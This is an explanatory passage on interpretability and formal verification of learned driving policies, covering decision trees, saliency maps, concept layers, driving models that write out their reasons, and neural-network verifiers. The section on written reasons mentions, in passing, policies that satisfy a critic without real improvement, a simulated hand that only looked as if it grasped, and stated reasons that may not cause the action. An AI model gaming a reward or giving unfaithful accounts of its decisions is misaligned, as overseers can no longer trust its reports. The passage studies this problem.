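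Some of the loss may come from the copying method. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that VIPER's trees do badly when a tree is a poor approximation of the network. A tree that drives differently from the network might do well on the same task, but an algorithm that imitates the network will not search for one. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also finds that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size.

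Whether the loss in performance matters depends on which behaviour gets worse. A slower lap does not matter on a public road, but braking too late for a stationary car does, even if the decision tree's average reward is almost the same as the network's. Such events are so rare that they barely change the average.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

A maker who has distilled a tree can install it in the car, or keep the network in the car and show the tree to the assessor. The second option preserves the network's performance, but Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes applications should not rely on it. If the tree always agreed with the network, she points out, nobody would need the network. Where they disagree, the tree is a wrong description of what the network does. In a car that makes ten decisions a second, even 99 per cent agreement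 would mean one wrong description every ten seconds on average. For example, an assessor who read rule 2 of the five-rule tree would expect gentle braking for a stationary car 80 m away, when the network brakes hard.

Her other main claim is that making a model interpretable often doesn't make it less accurate, at least when the data has meaningful features. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS can use more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate on data from a Florida county. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Understanding the models helped her team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing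 the algorithm did.

She therefore considers a rule that would forbid black-box models in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how well an interpretable alternative performs. She concedes that interpretable models can take more work and computing time, that interpretability is harder to define for images, and that an overly broad mandate could discourage companies from developing useful products.

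The control experiments support Rudin on some points but not on others. The car-following task has three meaningful inputs, so she would expect a simple model to suffice, and the cart-pole result agrees with her. But her own examples are single predictions, while a policy acts repeatedly and each action changes the next state, so small errors can add up. In half-cheetah, racing and gear shifting, the policy meant to be simple either performed worse or wasn't simple. Rudin could reply that VIPER and the gear-shift study fit their trees with standard methods that do not search for the best tree, and she makes a similar complaint about comparisons in other fields. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she co-wrote, lists interpretable RL among ten unsolved technical challenges.

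Rudin's stricter rule applies only when performance is equal, so it leaves room for Alex London's point that demonstrated results can matter more than an explanation. But equal performance is hard to establish. Two policies can have the same reward and comfort in every test and still differ in how often they cause a fatal crash, and detecting the difference would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. The maker could therefore claim that its network is safer in rare emergencies, and an authority could not easily disprove the claim.

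The weaker rule avoids this problem. A maker of the following car would have to train the best decision tree it can, publish the tree's results next to the network's, and list the states where the two disagree. This would take little work for a policy with three inputs. An assessor could then examine the disagreements one by one, starting with those where only one of the two policies brakes in time.

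## Can explanations of a neural network's decisions be trusted?

A manufacturer may keep the neural network in the car because the best decision tree it can fit brakes too late. Nobody can read the network, but researchers have developed several methods for explaining a single decision, such as why the car braked at a particular moment. These explanations take the form of pictures, numbers or sentences. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually caused the decision. Many explanations seem right without being faithful, and an investigator who sees only the explanation and the action cannot tell whether the explanation is faithful. To find out, she has to change something and see whether the action changes too.

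### The gradient of one braking decision

The simplest method measures how much the action changes when one input changes slightly. This quantity is the gradient, and for the following car an engineer can calculate it exactly from the network's formula:

∂a/∂s = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

D₁ and D₂ contain the slopes of the tanh curves in the two hidden layers at the current state. The result is three numbers, one for each input.

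Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m behind a lead car travelling at 18 m/s, and brakes at 1.3 m/s². The gradient of its acceleration might be 0.10 for the gap, −0.55 for its own speed and 0.40 for the lead car's speed. One more metre of gap would then weaken the braking by 0.10 m/s², and a lead car going 1 m/s faster would weaken it by 0.40 m/s².

The car's own speed seems to matter most, but the three numbers don't all have the same units. If the engineer measured the gap in kilometres, its number would be 100. She can correct for this by multiplying each number by how much its input usually varies. With 15 m for the gap and 3 m/s for the speeds, the results are 1.5, 1.65 and 1.2, so the inputs matter about equally. If she uses 20 m for the gap instead, the gap matters most. The ranking therefore depends partly on the amounts of variation she chooses, which are not part of the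 network.

The gradient is least useful in an emergency. Suppose a stationary car is 20 m ahead, the network's formula gives −4.2 m/s², and the car limits braking to 3 m/s². With a slightly longer gap, the car would still brake at 3 m/s², so all three numbers in the gradient are zero. The engineer can calculate the gradient of the formula without the limit, but that would explain the −4.2 m/s², which the car didn't use.

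For a policy that works from images, the gradient has one value per pixel, and researchers draw it as a heat map called a saliency map. Other versions blur a small patch of the image, or cover one object, and measure how much the network's output changes. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, object that such altered images could never occur in the game the network learned to play, so its response to them may mean little. The same problem arises with a car that is following another. An engineer who wants to remove the gap between the cars from the input has to replace it with some number. Zero would mean that the cars are touching, and the average gap would mean that they are an average distance apart, so both values still describe a gap.

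### Moving the bricks in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps to make a total of 46 claims about policies trained with RL. All 46 claims treated the bright areas of the map as what the policy was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims came with any further experiment. Some could hardly have been tested, such as the claim that a policy had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

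They then tested a claim about the video game Breakout, in which a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Trained policies often knock a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it, and saliency maps can be bright around the tunnel. Many people concluded that the policies had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the maps should be equally bright around a tunnel in another place.

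The team used a version of the game that let them move objects instead of altering pixels. They shifted the bricks sideways and also mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and the paddle. If the claim were right, the bright area would have moved with the tunnel, but it didn't. The result comes from one type of policy with standard settings, and it doesn't show what the policy was responding to. But it shows that a sensible reading of a saliency map can be wrong, and nobody would have noticed the error without moving the bricks. Atrey and colleagues conclude that the maps are good for suggesting hypotheses, which then need testing.

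Huber, Limmer and André (2022) later compared five of these methods on four Atari games in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* and found that none was the best choice in every situation. One test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be showing anything the policy learned. One method had problems with this test, and the team proposed a fix. A second test removed the pixels that each map ranked highest and measured how strongly the network reacted.

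An assessor of the following car can run the equivalent of the Breakout experiment in an afternoon. To test the claim that the car brakes because the lead car is slow, she changes the lead car's speed, keeps the gap and the following car's speed fixed, and observes the following car's acceleration. If the policy uses camera images, she needs a simulator that can redraw the whole scene, and the result is only as reliable as the simulator's rendering.

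### The smallest change that would have prevented the braking

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have altered the action. The following car's action is a continuous number, so the investigator first has to decide what counts as altered. Suppose she wants to know what would have kept the car from braking at all. If π(s) is the policy's acceleration in state s, she looks for the smallest change δ that satisfies

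π(s + δ) ≥ 0

In the example above, the car braked at 1.3 m/s². If the gradient stays roughly the same nearby, any of these changes would have been enough:

| Change | Gap | Own speed | Lead car's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the car brakes) | 30 m | 20 m/s | 18 m/s |
| Gap only | 43 m | 20 m/s | 18 m/s |
| Own speed only | 30 m | 17.6 m/s | 18 m/s |
| Lead car's speed only | 30 m | 20 m/s | 21.3 m/s |
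| All three | 34.6 m | 19 m/s | 18.7 m/s |

The last row has the smallest overall change if she measures the change in each input against that input's usual variation. She should run the network on every row, because the gradient is only reliable close to the original state.

Once she has done that, the counterfactual is a fact about the policy, which a saliency map can't give her. If a roadside camera shows that the lead car was really doing 22 m/s, the investigator also knows that the error in the measured speed was enough to cause the braking, because with the correct speed the self-driving car would only have limited its acceleration.

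However, all four changes are equally true, and they suggest different explanations. A maker could tell a court that the car ahead was too slow, while the other side could say that the maker's car was too fast, and both would be describing the same policy. An honest report would include all the changes and how the investigator measured their size.

The method is harder to use on images. Changing many pixels by amounts too small for a person to see can alter a network's output, so the mathematically smallest change is often one that nobody would accept as a reason for the decision. Researchers therefore restrict the search to meaningful changes, such as removing a parked van from the picture.

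### Splitting the expected return

RL offers a kind of explanation that other learned systems lack, because training used a reward with several parts. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, estimate each part of the future return separately. For the following car, the split would be

Q(s, a) = Q_progress(s, a) + Q_comfort(s, a) + Q_collision(s, a)

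An engineer can then compare two actions part by part. When the car is 12 m behind another and closing at 8 m/s, most of the difference between braking and accelerating would be in the collision part. The split can also help her find faults. With the reward function that encourages tailgating, she would see the gain in progress outweigh the loss through collisions. The split also gives her an estimate of the crash risk, which the reward function doesn't contain.

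Whether such an explanation is faithful depends on the training algorithm. Some policies calculate Q for every possible action and choose the action with the highest total, so the parts of Q determine the choice. A policy trained with PPO does not use these values while driving. The split then describes the consequences that another network predicts for an action, and the policy may have produced the action for some other reason.

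In *xSRL*, a 2025 conference paper, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues applied the idea to safety. They take a finished policy and train two more networks, one to estimate the future task reward and one to estimate the future cost of breaking safety rules. They also group similar states, label each group in English and draw a graph of how the policy moves between the groups, with each group's average reward and risk. The method works for any policy because it doesn't need access to the policy's internals. For the same reason, the two estimates cannot be what caused the action.

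The team measured how well the graphs matched five simulated agents that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. For an undisturbed agent, the graph predicted the right action in 63.4 per cent of steps. This fell to 42.8 per cent when an attacker interfered with the agent, and to between 32 and 34 per cent for three agents with added safety measures. According to the paper's introduction, the error in the risk estimates is below 33.5 per cent, but its table of results shows an error that low for only one of the five agents. The errors for the other four range from 43 to 63 per cent. Rudin's objection to a tree that agrees with a network 99 per cent of the time applies much more strongly to these graphs.

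The risk estimates were still useful to a developer. When the team forced bad actions on the undisturbed agent in states that the graph marked as risky, at an attack rate of 50 per cent, its safety fell by about 72 per cent. A rough map of a policy's weak points can help someone who will test them anyway, even if it would be poor evidence of why the agent took a particular turn.

### Networks that have to decide through named concepts

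Another approach changes the network so that the explanation is part of the calculation. The network first has to express the scene as a short list of concepts that people have named, and its last stage can use only that list. For the following car, the concepts might be "lead car braking", "gap too short" and "road clear", each with a value from 0 to 1. The last stage might be

a = −2.0 × braking − 1.5 × short + 1.0 × clear

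With concept values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the car brakes at 2.0 m/s², and the first concept contributes 1.8 m/s² of that. Setting that concept to zero removes almost all the braking, which shows that the concept caused it.

In September 2026, researchers from MIT and the self-driving company Motional described a system of this type, CW-Net, in *Nature*. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers inserted a concept layer into the middle of an existing driving planner and trained it on 130 million labelled scenes. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* adds that the concepts feed into the last stage, which scores the possible paths. Neither MIT nor Motional mentions RL in its account of the planner, so the work is evidence about learned driving in general, not RL specifically.

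*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a test of a concept layer in a Motional robotaxi with a safety driver. The car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the operator assumed that the cone was the reason. The car still stopped after the team removed the cone, which disproved the operator's explanation. The concept layer's display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

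In a second case, a separate emergency braking system reliably stopped the car for a cyclist, and the driver wrongly believed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. The display showed that it had not, and MIT News reports that the planner's chosen path would have led to a collision. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the policy can therefore fail to explain why the car stopped, because other components can also brake.

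Tomov, an engineer at Motional and one of the paper's senior authors, calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the planner acts only on the concepts. This strongly supports the link between a concept and the chosen path, but the link between a concept's name and what the network detected is weaker. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that concept values can carry information that their names do not suggest. When one car follows another, the difference between 0.90 and 0.93 for "lead car braking" might encode the following car's own speed. The last stage could use this information without anyone reading the display knowing. If the developers provided no concept for a cause, that cause would also have to appear under another name or not at all.

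Inserting the concept layer also produces a new planner, and the explanations apply to that planner, not to the original if the maker ships that instead. Tomov puts the difference in driving performance between the new planner and leading planners at less than 1 per cent, but two planners with the same average performance may brake for different things.

### Driving models that write down their reasons

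A newer type of driving system combines a language model with a planner and produces a sentence about each manoeuvre. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a short chain of reasons, and then generates a path for about the next six seconds, using the written reasons as one input. NVIDIA first trained the model on driving examples paired with explanations, then used RL to improve both the reasons and their agreement with the path.

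The team took more care with the examples than some earlier projects had. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, the explanations in many older data sets were vague ("be cautious") or mentioned irrelevant facts such as sunny weather. Some referred to events after the decision, because the labelling process had used the whole video clip.

RL raised the quality of the reasoning by 45 per cent, as judged by another large model, and its consistency with the driven path by 37 per cent. The model planned up to 12 per cent more accurately in difficult cases than a version that planned paths without reasons, and it left the road 35 per cent less often in simulation. NVIDIA advertises the explanations as a means of transparency and safety auditing in *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026).

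An auditor needs to know whether the written reasons caused the path, which none of these figures can tell her. Let o be the camera images, z the written reasons and a the path. The model works like this:

P(a, z | o) = P(z | o) × P(a | z, o)

The last term contains both z and o, so the images can influence the path directly as well as through the text. The network could detect from the images a need to brake, generate a sentence that fits braking, and then generate the path without using that sentence. It would receive the same reward for consistency as if the path had depended on the sentence.

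As an extreme case, suppose a small program reads the following car's acceleration and prints "slowing for the car ahead" whenever it is below −1 m/s². The text would always match the action, but deleting the program would not change the car's acceleration.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. The better paths from *Alpamayo-R1* are evidence that its reasoning improves driving. Practice in writing reasons may improve what the network extracts from the images, even if the path never depends on the finished text. Researchers can test whether it does by overwriting the text. If they replace "keep lane" with "turn right", a model whose text determines its path must turn right. Foutter and colleagues also show mathematically that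 faithfulness implies consistency, but not the reverse.

They also compared Alpamayo models before and after RL on 200 driving scenes. An annotator judged whether the models' stated reasons differed and whether they matched the scene, and they measured how far each path was from the one a human had driven. The sideways position improved most reliably when the reasons also improved. But RL often improved the path when the reasons stayed the same or got worse, which suggests that the path did not depend much on them. The sample is small and the evidence is only correlational, so it cannot establish how often the model chose a path without relying on its stated reasons.

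Foutter's team then trained a critic to check whether the description matches the scene, whether each step follows from the one before, and whether the path matches the stated manoeuvre. Using this critic as a reward in RL improved the consistency score by 4 per cent over the best existing method for aligning reasons and actions, and by 18 per cent over training on path error alone. The team also edited pictures, for instance to remove an obstacle that the model had given as its reason for changing lanes, and their model responded to such changes 1.6 times as well as an existing one. This result is more convincing than the consistency score, because it tests whether the stated reason makes a difference to what the model does. A policy rewarded by a critic may learn only to satisfy the critic, as happened with the simulated hand that learned to look as if it were grasping.

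Some systems do not connect the explanation to the decision. In *DrivingBench* (2026), general-purpose AI models drive a Toyota Corolla at up to 3.5 m/s. With every command, the model must write about thirty words on what it sees and what the command is for. According to the instructions, this text is logged for the operator and never changes what the car does. Such a log may help someone follow a test drive, but an investigator who treated it as the cause of a manoeuvre would be relying on text that the car's software ignores.

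### Do explanations help people find faults?

Even a completely faithful explanation may not help its reader. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* by asking about 3,800 people to predict New York apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. The formula used either two features or eight, but its predictions were the same in both cases. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others could also see how the formula weighted each feature. This explanation was completely faithful because it was the formula itself.

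Participants who saw the formula with two features were best at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its advice more closely when it was good. When the formula made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, people who could see its workings were less likely than those who could not to notice and correct the mistake. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted them. The participants were not engineers and the task did not involve driving, but the experiment shows that someone may be able to predict what a system will do and still fail to notice that it is wrong.

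In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained image classifiers to rely on a wrong cue, then checked whether explanations, including saliency maps, would reveal it. The methods did badly when the user did not know which cue to look for, especially if it was hard to see, like a slight blur in the background. Some maps also pointed to a wrong cue in networks that did not use it. An assessor of a driving policy usually does not know which cue to look for either. If she already suspected that the policy was following the kerb instead of the lane markings, she could test that without a saliency map.

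Results with RL are mixed. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues showed 124 people a policy playing a simple strategy game. One group got saliency maps, one got bars that split the expected return into its parts, one got both and one got neither. Only the group that got both described the policy significantly better than the group that got neither.

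Shefin and colleagues recruited 270 people, 30 for each of nine combinations of explanation and safety measure. Participants watched videos of an agent and then said what it would do, why, and whether it would succeed.

| Explanation | Correct answers, unsafe agents | Correct answers, safe agents | Picked the safer agent (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and risk values | 48% | 69% | 40–93% |
| Graph of the policy | 60% | 74% | 80–90% |
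| Graph with both values (xSRL) | 60% | 77% | 70–90% |

Adding the reward and risk values to the graph made no difference for unsafe agents, where a reader needs to find a fault. It did not help people pick the safer of two agents either. On average, 84 per cent chose correctly with the plain graph and 81 per cent with xSRL. Everyone had also seen videos in which the unprotected agent failed and the protected one succeeded, so many people might have picked the safer agent from the videos alone. There was no group without an explanation to test this.

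The CW-Net trials provide better evidence that explanations can help with debugging. There were only two cases on the track, but in both the display pointed to specific errors that the team then confirmed and an engineer could act on. Both times, the driver had watched the car stop repeatedly and still guessed wrong at first. MIT News also reports that the explanations significantly improved people's predictions in larger online studies, which used situations recorded on Las Vegas roads. Those studies measured whether people could anticipate what the car would do, and the apartment experiment suggests that people who can do so may still miss its faults.

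### Explanations for the people in the car

A passenger cannot repair the policy, so studies with passengers and supervising drivers mostly measure how they feel and react. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015), in *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, put 64 people in a driving simulator with a car that sometimes braked by itself. Some heard what the car was doing ("the car is braking"), some heard the reason ("obstacle ahead") and some heard both. Those who heard only what the car was doing drove worst. People preferred hearing the reason alone, but they drove most safely when they heard both, even though this annoyed them. The researchers wrote the messages themselves and every reason was true, so the study did not test reasons generated by a network.

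*What Did My Car Say?* by Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) describes a simulated ride in which 232 people received explanations from an automated car, some of which contained errors. The errors lowered participants' trust and their opinion of how well the car drove, although the driving was identical. Conversely, a maker could raise passengers' opinion of a car by improving the wording of its explanations without changing the driving policy. For safety assurance, high trust scores are therefore not evidence that the car is safe or that its explanations are faithful.

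A supervising driver needs to trust the policy less when it is wrong. In the cyclist case, the driver had been reassured because the car always stopped, but became more careful after seeing on the display that the planner was ignoring the cyclist. Tomov reports that later analysis proved the caution right. Even so, a supervisor has very little time to use such a display. At 20 m/s, the car travels 20 metres while the driver spends one second reading it, which is two-thirds of the gap in the braking example.

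## Can a learned policy be proved safe?

A mathematical proof can cover every state in a stated range, whereas an explanation covers one decision and a test covers only the states that someone tried. The engineer does not have to understand the network to get such a proof. She gives a program called a verifier the network's weights, a range of inputs and a condition on the output. For example, the condition might be that the car must brake whenever the gap is 20 to 30 m and closing at 5 to 6 m/s. The verifier either proves the condition, finds a state that violates it or runs out of time.

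After retraining, an engineer can run the same check on the new weights, whereas a test fleet would have to start accumulating miles again. An outside assessor can also run the check, but only if the maker provides the weights.

### Bounds on a tiny braking network

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units. The first input, x₁, is the gap divided by 100 m, and the second, x₂, is the closing speed divided by 10 m/s. The units use ReLU, a common alternative to the tanh curve that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone:

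h₁ = ReLU(2x₂ − x₁)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

brake = h₁ − h₂

An output of 1 means braking at 3 m/s², and a negative output means accelerating. The engineer wants to know what the network does when x₁ is between 0.2 and 0.3 and x₂ is between 0.5 and 0.6.

In that range, 2x₂ lies between 1.0 and 1.2. Subtracting x₁ leaves at least 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 and at most 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, so h₁ lies between 0.7 and 1.0. The input to the second unit is at most 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so h₂ is always 0. The output is therefore at least 0.7, and the car brakes at 2.1 m/s² or more in all of the infinitely many states in the range. Verifiers calculate interval bounds for larger networks in the same way, one layer at a time.

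### Why the bounds become loose

The calculation is less successful with another small network, which has a single input x between 0 and 1:

brake = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

As x increases, the output rises from 0 to 0.5 and then stays there, so it is never negative. But the first unit lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so interval bounds put the output between −0.5 and 1. The lower bound combines the first unit's value at x = 0 with the second unit's value at x = 1, although x cannot be both at once. With these bounds alone, the engineer cannot rule out that the car accelerates.

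She can fix this by splitting the range at 0.5. In the lower half, the second unit is 0 and the output lies between 0 and 0.5. In the upper half, the first unit is at least 0.5 and the second is at most 0.5, so the output is at least 0. Branch-and-bound methods automate this by calculating bounds for the whole range, splitting it wherever the bounds are too loose to decide, and continuing until they prove every part or find a counterexample.

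A verifier can also carry formulas through the network instead of numbers. In the upper half, both units are on, and x − (x − 0.5) is exactly 0.5, which intervals alone would miss. Exact methods extend this idea to the whole network. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and once a solver fixes which units are on, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. Two layers of 64 units have 2¹²⁸ on/off combinations, about 3 × 10³⁸. Most never occur, but the solver still has to exclude them. The following car's tanh units have no on and off states, so a verifier encloses each curve between straight lines and splits the range where the lines are too far apart.

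*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that interval methods often give useless bounds over large ranges. According to *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026), exact methods are hard to scale to many variables and deeper networks. An engineer therefore has to choose between a fast method that may be inconclusive and an exact method that may never finish.

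### From one decision to a whole journey

The proof for the tiny braking network covers only single decisions. From 20 m away and closing at 6 m/s, the car needs to brake at 0.9 m/s² to match the lead car's speed in time, so 2.1 m/s² is enough if it keeps braking. But within half a second the closing speed drops below 5 m/s, where the proof no longer applies.

Reachability analysis extends the calculation to a whole journey by combining the policy with a model of the vehicle. The verifier starts with a range of states, bounds the policy's action, calculates which states the car could be in a tenth of a second later, and repeats these steps from the new states. If none of the calculated ranges includes a collision, the car cannot collide within the period analyzed from any state in the starting range.

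The looseness of the bounds now accumulates from step to step. Suppose the lead car keeps a constant speed. After the first step, interval bounds put the closing speed between 4.70 and 5.79 m/s. The true range is narrower, 4.76 to 5.73 m/s, because the car brakes hardest when it is closing fastest. After one second, the bounds have widened to between 2.4 and 4.6 m/s, while the true range has narrowed to between 3.1 and 3.9 m/s. On a longer trip, the calculated range may eventually include a crash that cannot happen.

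Current tools limit this growth by tracking how the variables depend on one another and splitting the starting range. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them on twelve control tasks. One task closely resembles the following car, though its network is based on a conventional predictive controller, not on RL. The car travels at 30 to 30.2 m/s, 79 to 100 m behind a slightly faster car, which then brakes at 2 m/s². All four tools proved that for the next five seconds the gap stays above 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds.

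| Task | Network | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | Five layers of 20 units, not RL | 5 s | Proved by four tools in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | Two layers of 64, ordinary RL | 6 s | Proved by two tools in 135 and 412 s |
| The same robot | Two layers of 64, RL adapted for verification | 6 s | Proved by four tools in 2 to 33 s |
| Spacecraft docking | Two layers of 256, RL | 40 s | Not proved |

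The car-following proof takes three seconds but covers a narrow range of situations. The period it covers ends with the lead car still travelling at about 23 m/s. It also lets each car's starting speed vary by only 0.2 m/s, so covering all speeds up to 40 m/s and all gaps up to 100 m would take some 200,000 such proofs. A car maker could easily run them in about a week of computing if the other ranges were no harder to prove.

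Training the robot's second network on ranges of states instead of single points cut one tool's computing time from 412 seconds to 2.3. The docking task looked safe in simulations, but the tools could not prove that the spacecraft keeps to a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. One tool did prove it for a range of starting speeds half as wide.

None of the twelve tasks uses a network with more than a thousand units or more than twelve inputs. The tasks were the same as in 2025, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the tools could solve almost the same ones as they could then, though one tool had become much faster.

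### A racing car in a hallway

The most instructive test of such proofs on a real machine with an RL policy is still *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019), which used a small racing car that drives around a square loop of hallways. The car senses the walls only by lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. The team fixed the throttle, giving a top speed of about 2.4 m/s, so the policy only had to steer, which it did ten times a second.

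They trained the networks in simulation with two RL algorithms, DDPG and TD3. The reward was 10 points for every step without a crash and −100 for a crash. Outside the turns, they also subtracted 0.05 times the square of the steering angle, partly because smooth steering is easier to verify. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 tanh units.

The team set out to prove that the car never comes within 0.3 m of a wall during the first seven seconds, which take it around one corner, if it starts anywhere in a 20 cm strip in the middle of the hallway. Their tool, Verisig, turned the network into equations and combined them with equations for the car and the lidar. Bounds computed for the whole strip at once would have been too loose, so the team cut it into slices 0.5 cm wide, and into thinner ones where that failed.

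Verisig proved the property for seven of the twelve networks that used 21 lidar beams. For four others, it had not finished after ten hours on the thinnest slices, and it crashed on the last. A slice took between one and two and a half hours on average, so a full proof for one network needed at least 40 hours of processor time. With 41 beams, a slice took more than three hours, and 2 of the 100 slices did not finish within a day. Verisig could not verify either of the networks that used 61 beams, and the car's lidar has 1,081 beams.

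The network accounted for only about a tenth of the computing time. Most of the rest went into modelling the car and its lidar. Near a corner, a beam may hit one wall or another depending on the car's position, and the verifier has to compute each case separately. When a beam runs almost parallel to a wall, a tiny uncertainty in the car's direction causes a large uncertainty in the measured distance.

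The team then let each of the twelve policies drive ten times in a real hallway with the same dimensions. Shiny surfaces there could deflect a beam, so that a wall seemed to be missing. With most of these surfaces covered, the cars avoided the walls in 109 of 120 runs. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour under these conditions. However, the seven verified policies were safe in 91 per cent of runs and the other five in 90 per cent, so the results do not show that verification made a difference.

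With the surfaces uncovered, two of the verified networks, both trained with DDPG, were safe in only 2 of 20 runs. An unverified network of the same size, trained the same way, was safe in 8 of 10. The proofs were correct but relied on the assumption that every beam reports the distance to the nearest wall. The team reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five beams around the corner, but could not train a policy that handled such faults.

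The five verified TD3 networks were safe in 45 of 50 runs in the same hallway. They were also easier to verify, since 0.5 cm slices were enough for them, while the two DDPG networks needed 0.2 cm slices. Difficulty in verifying a policy may therefore be a useful warning that it overreacts to small changes in its input. The evidence is thin, though, because the sixth TD3 network did just as well without a proof.

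### Proofs without a time limit

Reachability analysis covers only a limited number of seconds, but a Lyapunov function can show that a system settles at a target state, with no limit on how long it runs. The function assigns each state a number V, much like the energy of a pendulum that friction brings to rest. V must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step.

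Suppose a policy only has to remove a speed difference c and brakes at 0.5c. Each tenth of a second then multiplies c by 0.95, so V = c² falls by about 10 per cent per step and the difference dies out. For the following car, V has to combine the error in the gap with the speed difference, because a car that is too far behind must first go faster than the lead car to catch up. If V falls from every state where it is below some limit, a car that starts among those states stays there and approaches the target. Engineers call them the region of attraction. (A related kind of function, the barrier function, shows only that the car stays out of dangerous states.)

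V is hard to find by hand for a neural policy, so researchers train a second network to represent it. They use a verifier to search for states where V does not decrease, add these to the training data, and repeat the process until none are left. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, do this with ReLU networks by checking every region where the network is linear. They also prove that the problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in the worst case.

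*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) trains the policy and V together. It reports regions of attraction 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods, and proofs that run up to 10,000 times faster than with an older solver. The systems are still small. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) certifies a region for a vehicle following a path and leaves systems with more variables to future work. According to *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025), most learned controllers have no stability guarantee.

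A stable policy can also settle at the wrong target. When both cars travel at the same speed, the tiny braking network's output is −x₁, so the car accelerates however small the gap is. If the car starts in the middle of the range the braking proof covers, it brakes as the proof guarantees, then creeps closer, and after about 40 seconds the gap is one metre. An engineer could find a Lyapunov function proving that the car reliably settles, even though it would settle touching the other car.

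### Much larger networks, much smaller questions

Verifiers can handle far larger networks when they check the network alone, without a vehicle. In the 2026 round of an annual competition, thirteen tools tried to prove or refute conditions on such networks, as described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch-and-bound with linear formulas on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Only eight teams took part the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

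The largest network described in the 2026 report recognises objects in photographs and has 138 million parameters, about 30,000 times as many as the policy that drives the following car. But the tools only have to determine whether slight changes to some of a given picture's pixels can make the network misclassify it. In another set of problems, they have to show that a robot indoors still recognises an object when its camera moves, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof of this kind covers only one picture and small variations of it, while a car's camera takes a new picture many times a second.

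Training a network to be easier to verify doesn't solve this. One network in the competition, trained this way, classifies 84 per cent of small test pictures correctly. But a verifier can prove for only 66 per cent of the test pictures that the answer stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 0.8 per cent of the brightness range.

The verifiers themselves make mistakes. An early version of one tool gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, another tool gave 94, and the winner gave one. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds its results, which can matter close to the limit of a condition. In the long term, the organisers want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

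For a camera-based policy, the greater difficulty is stating what to prove. An engineer can describe all gaps between 20 and 30 m with two numbers, but nobody has a formula for all images that show a pedestrian. One workaround is to train another network to generate the images. In a competition problem about steering an aircraft along a taxiway, such a generator turns the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings into a camera image. The verifier treats the generator and the controller as one network with four inputs. The proof holds for every image the generator can produce, but a real camera may record something else, as the real lidar did in the hallway.

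### Other road users and the meaning of "safe"

A proof about traffic also needs assumptions about what other people will do. If the lead car may do anything, including reversing, no policy can be proved safe. If the proof assumes that the lead car never brakes harder than 2 m/s², as in the car-following task, it does not apply when that car makes an emergency stop. Every additional car, cyclist or pedestrian needs a similar assumption and multiplies the number of possible situations.

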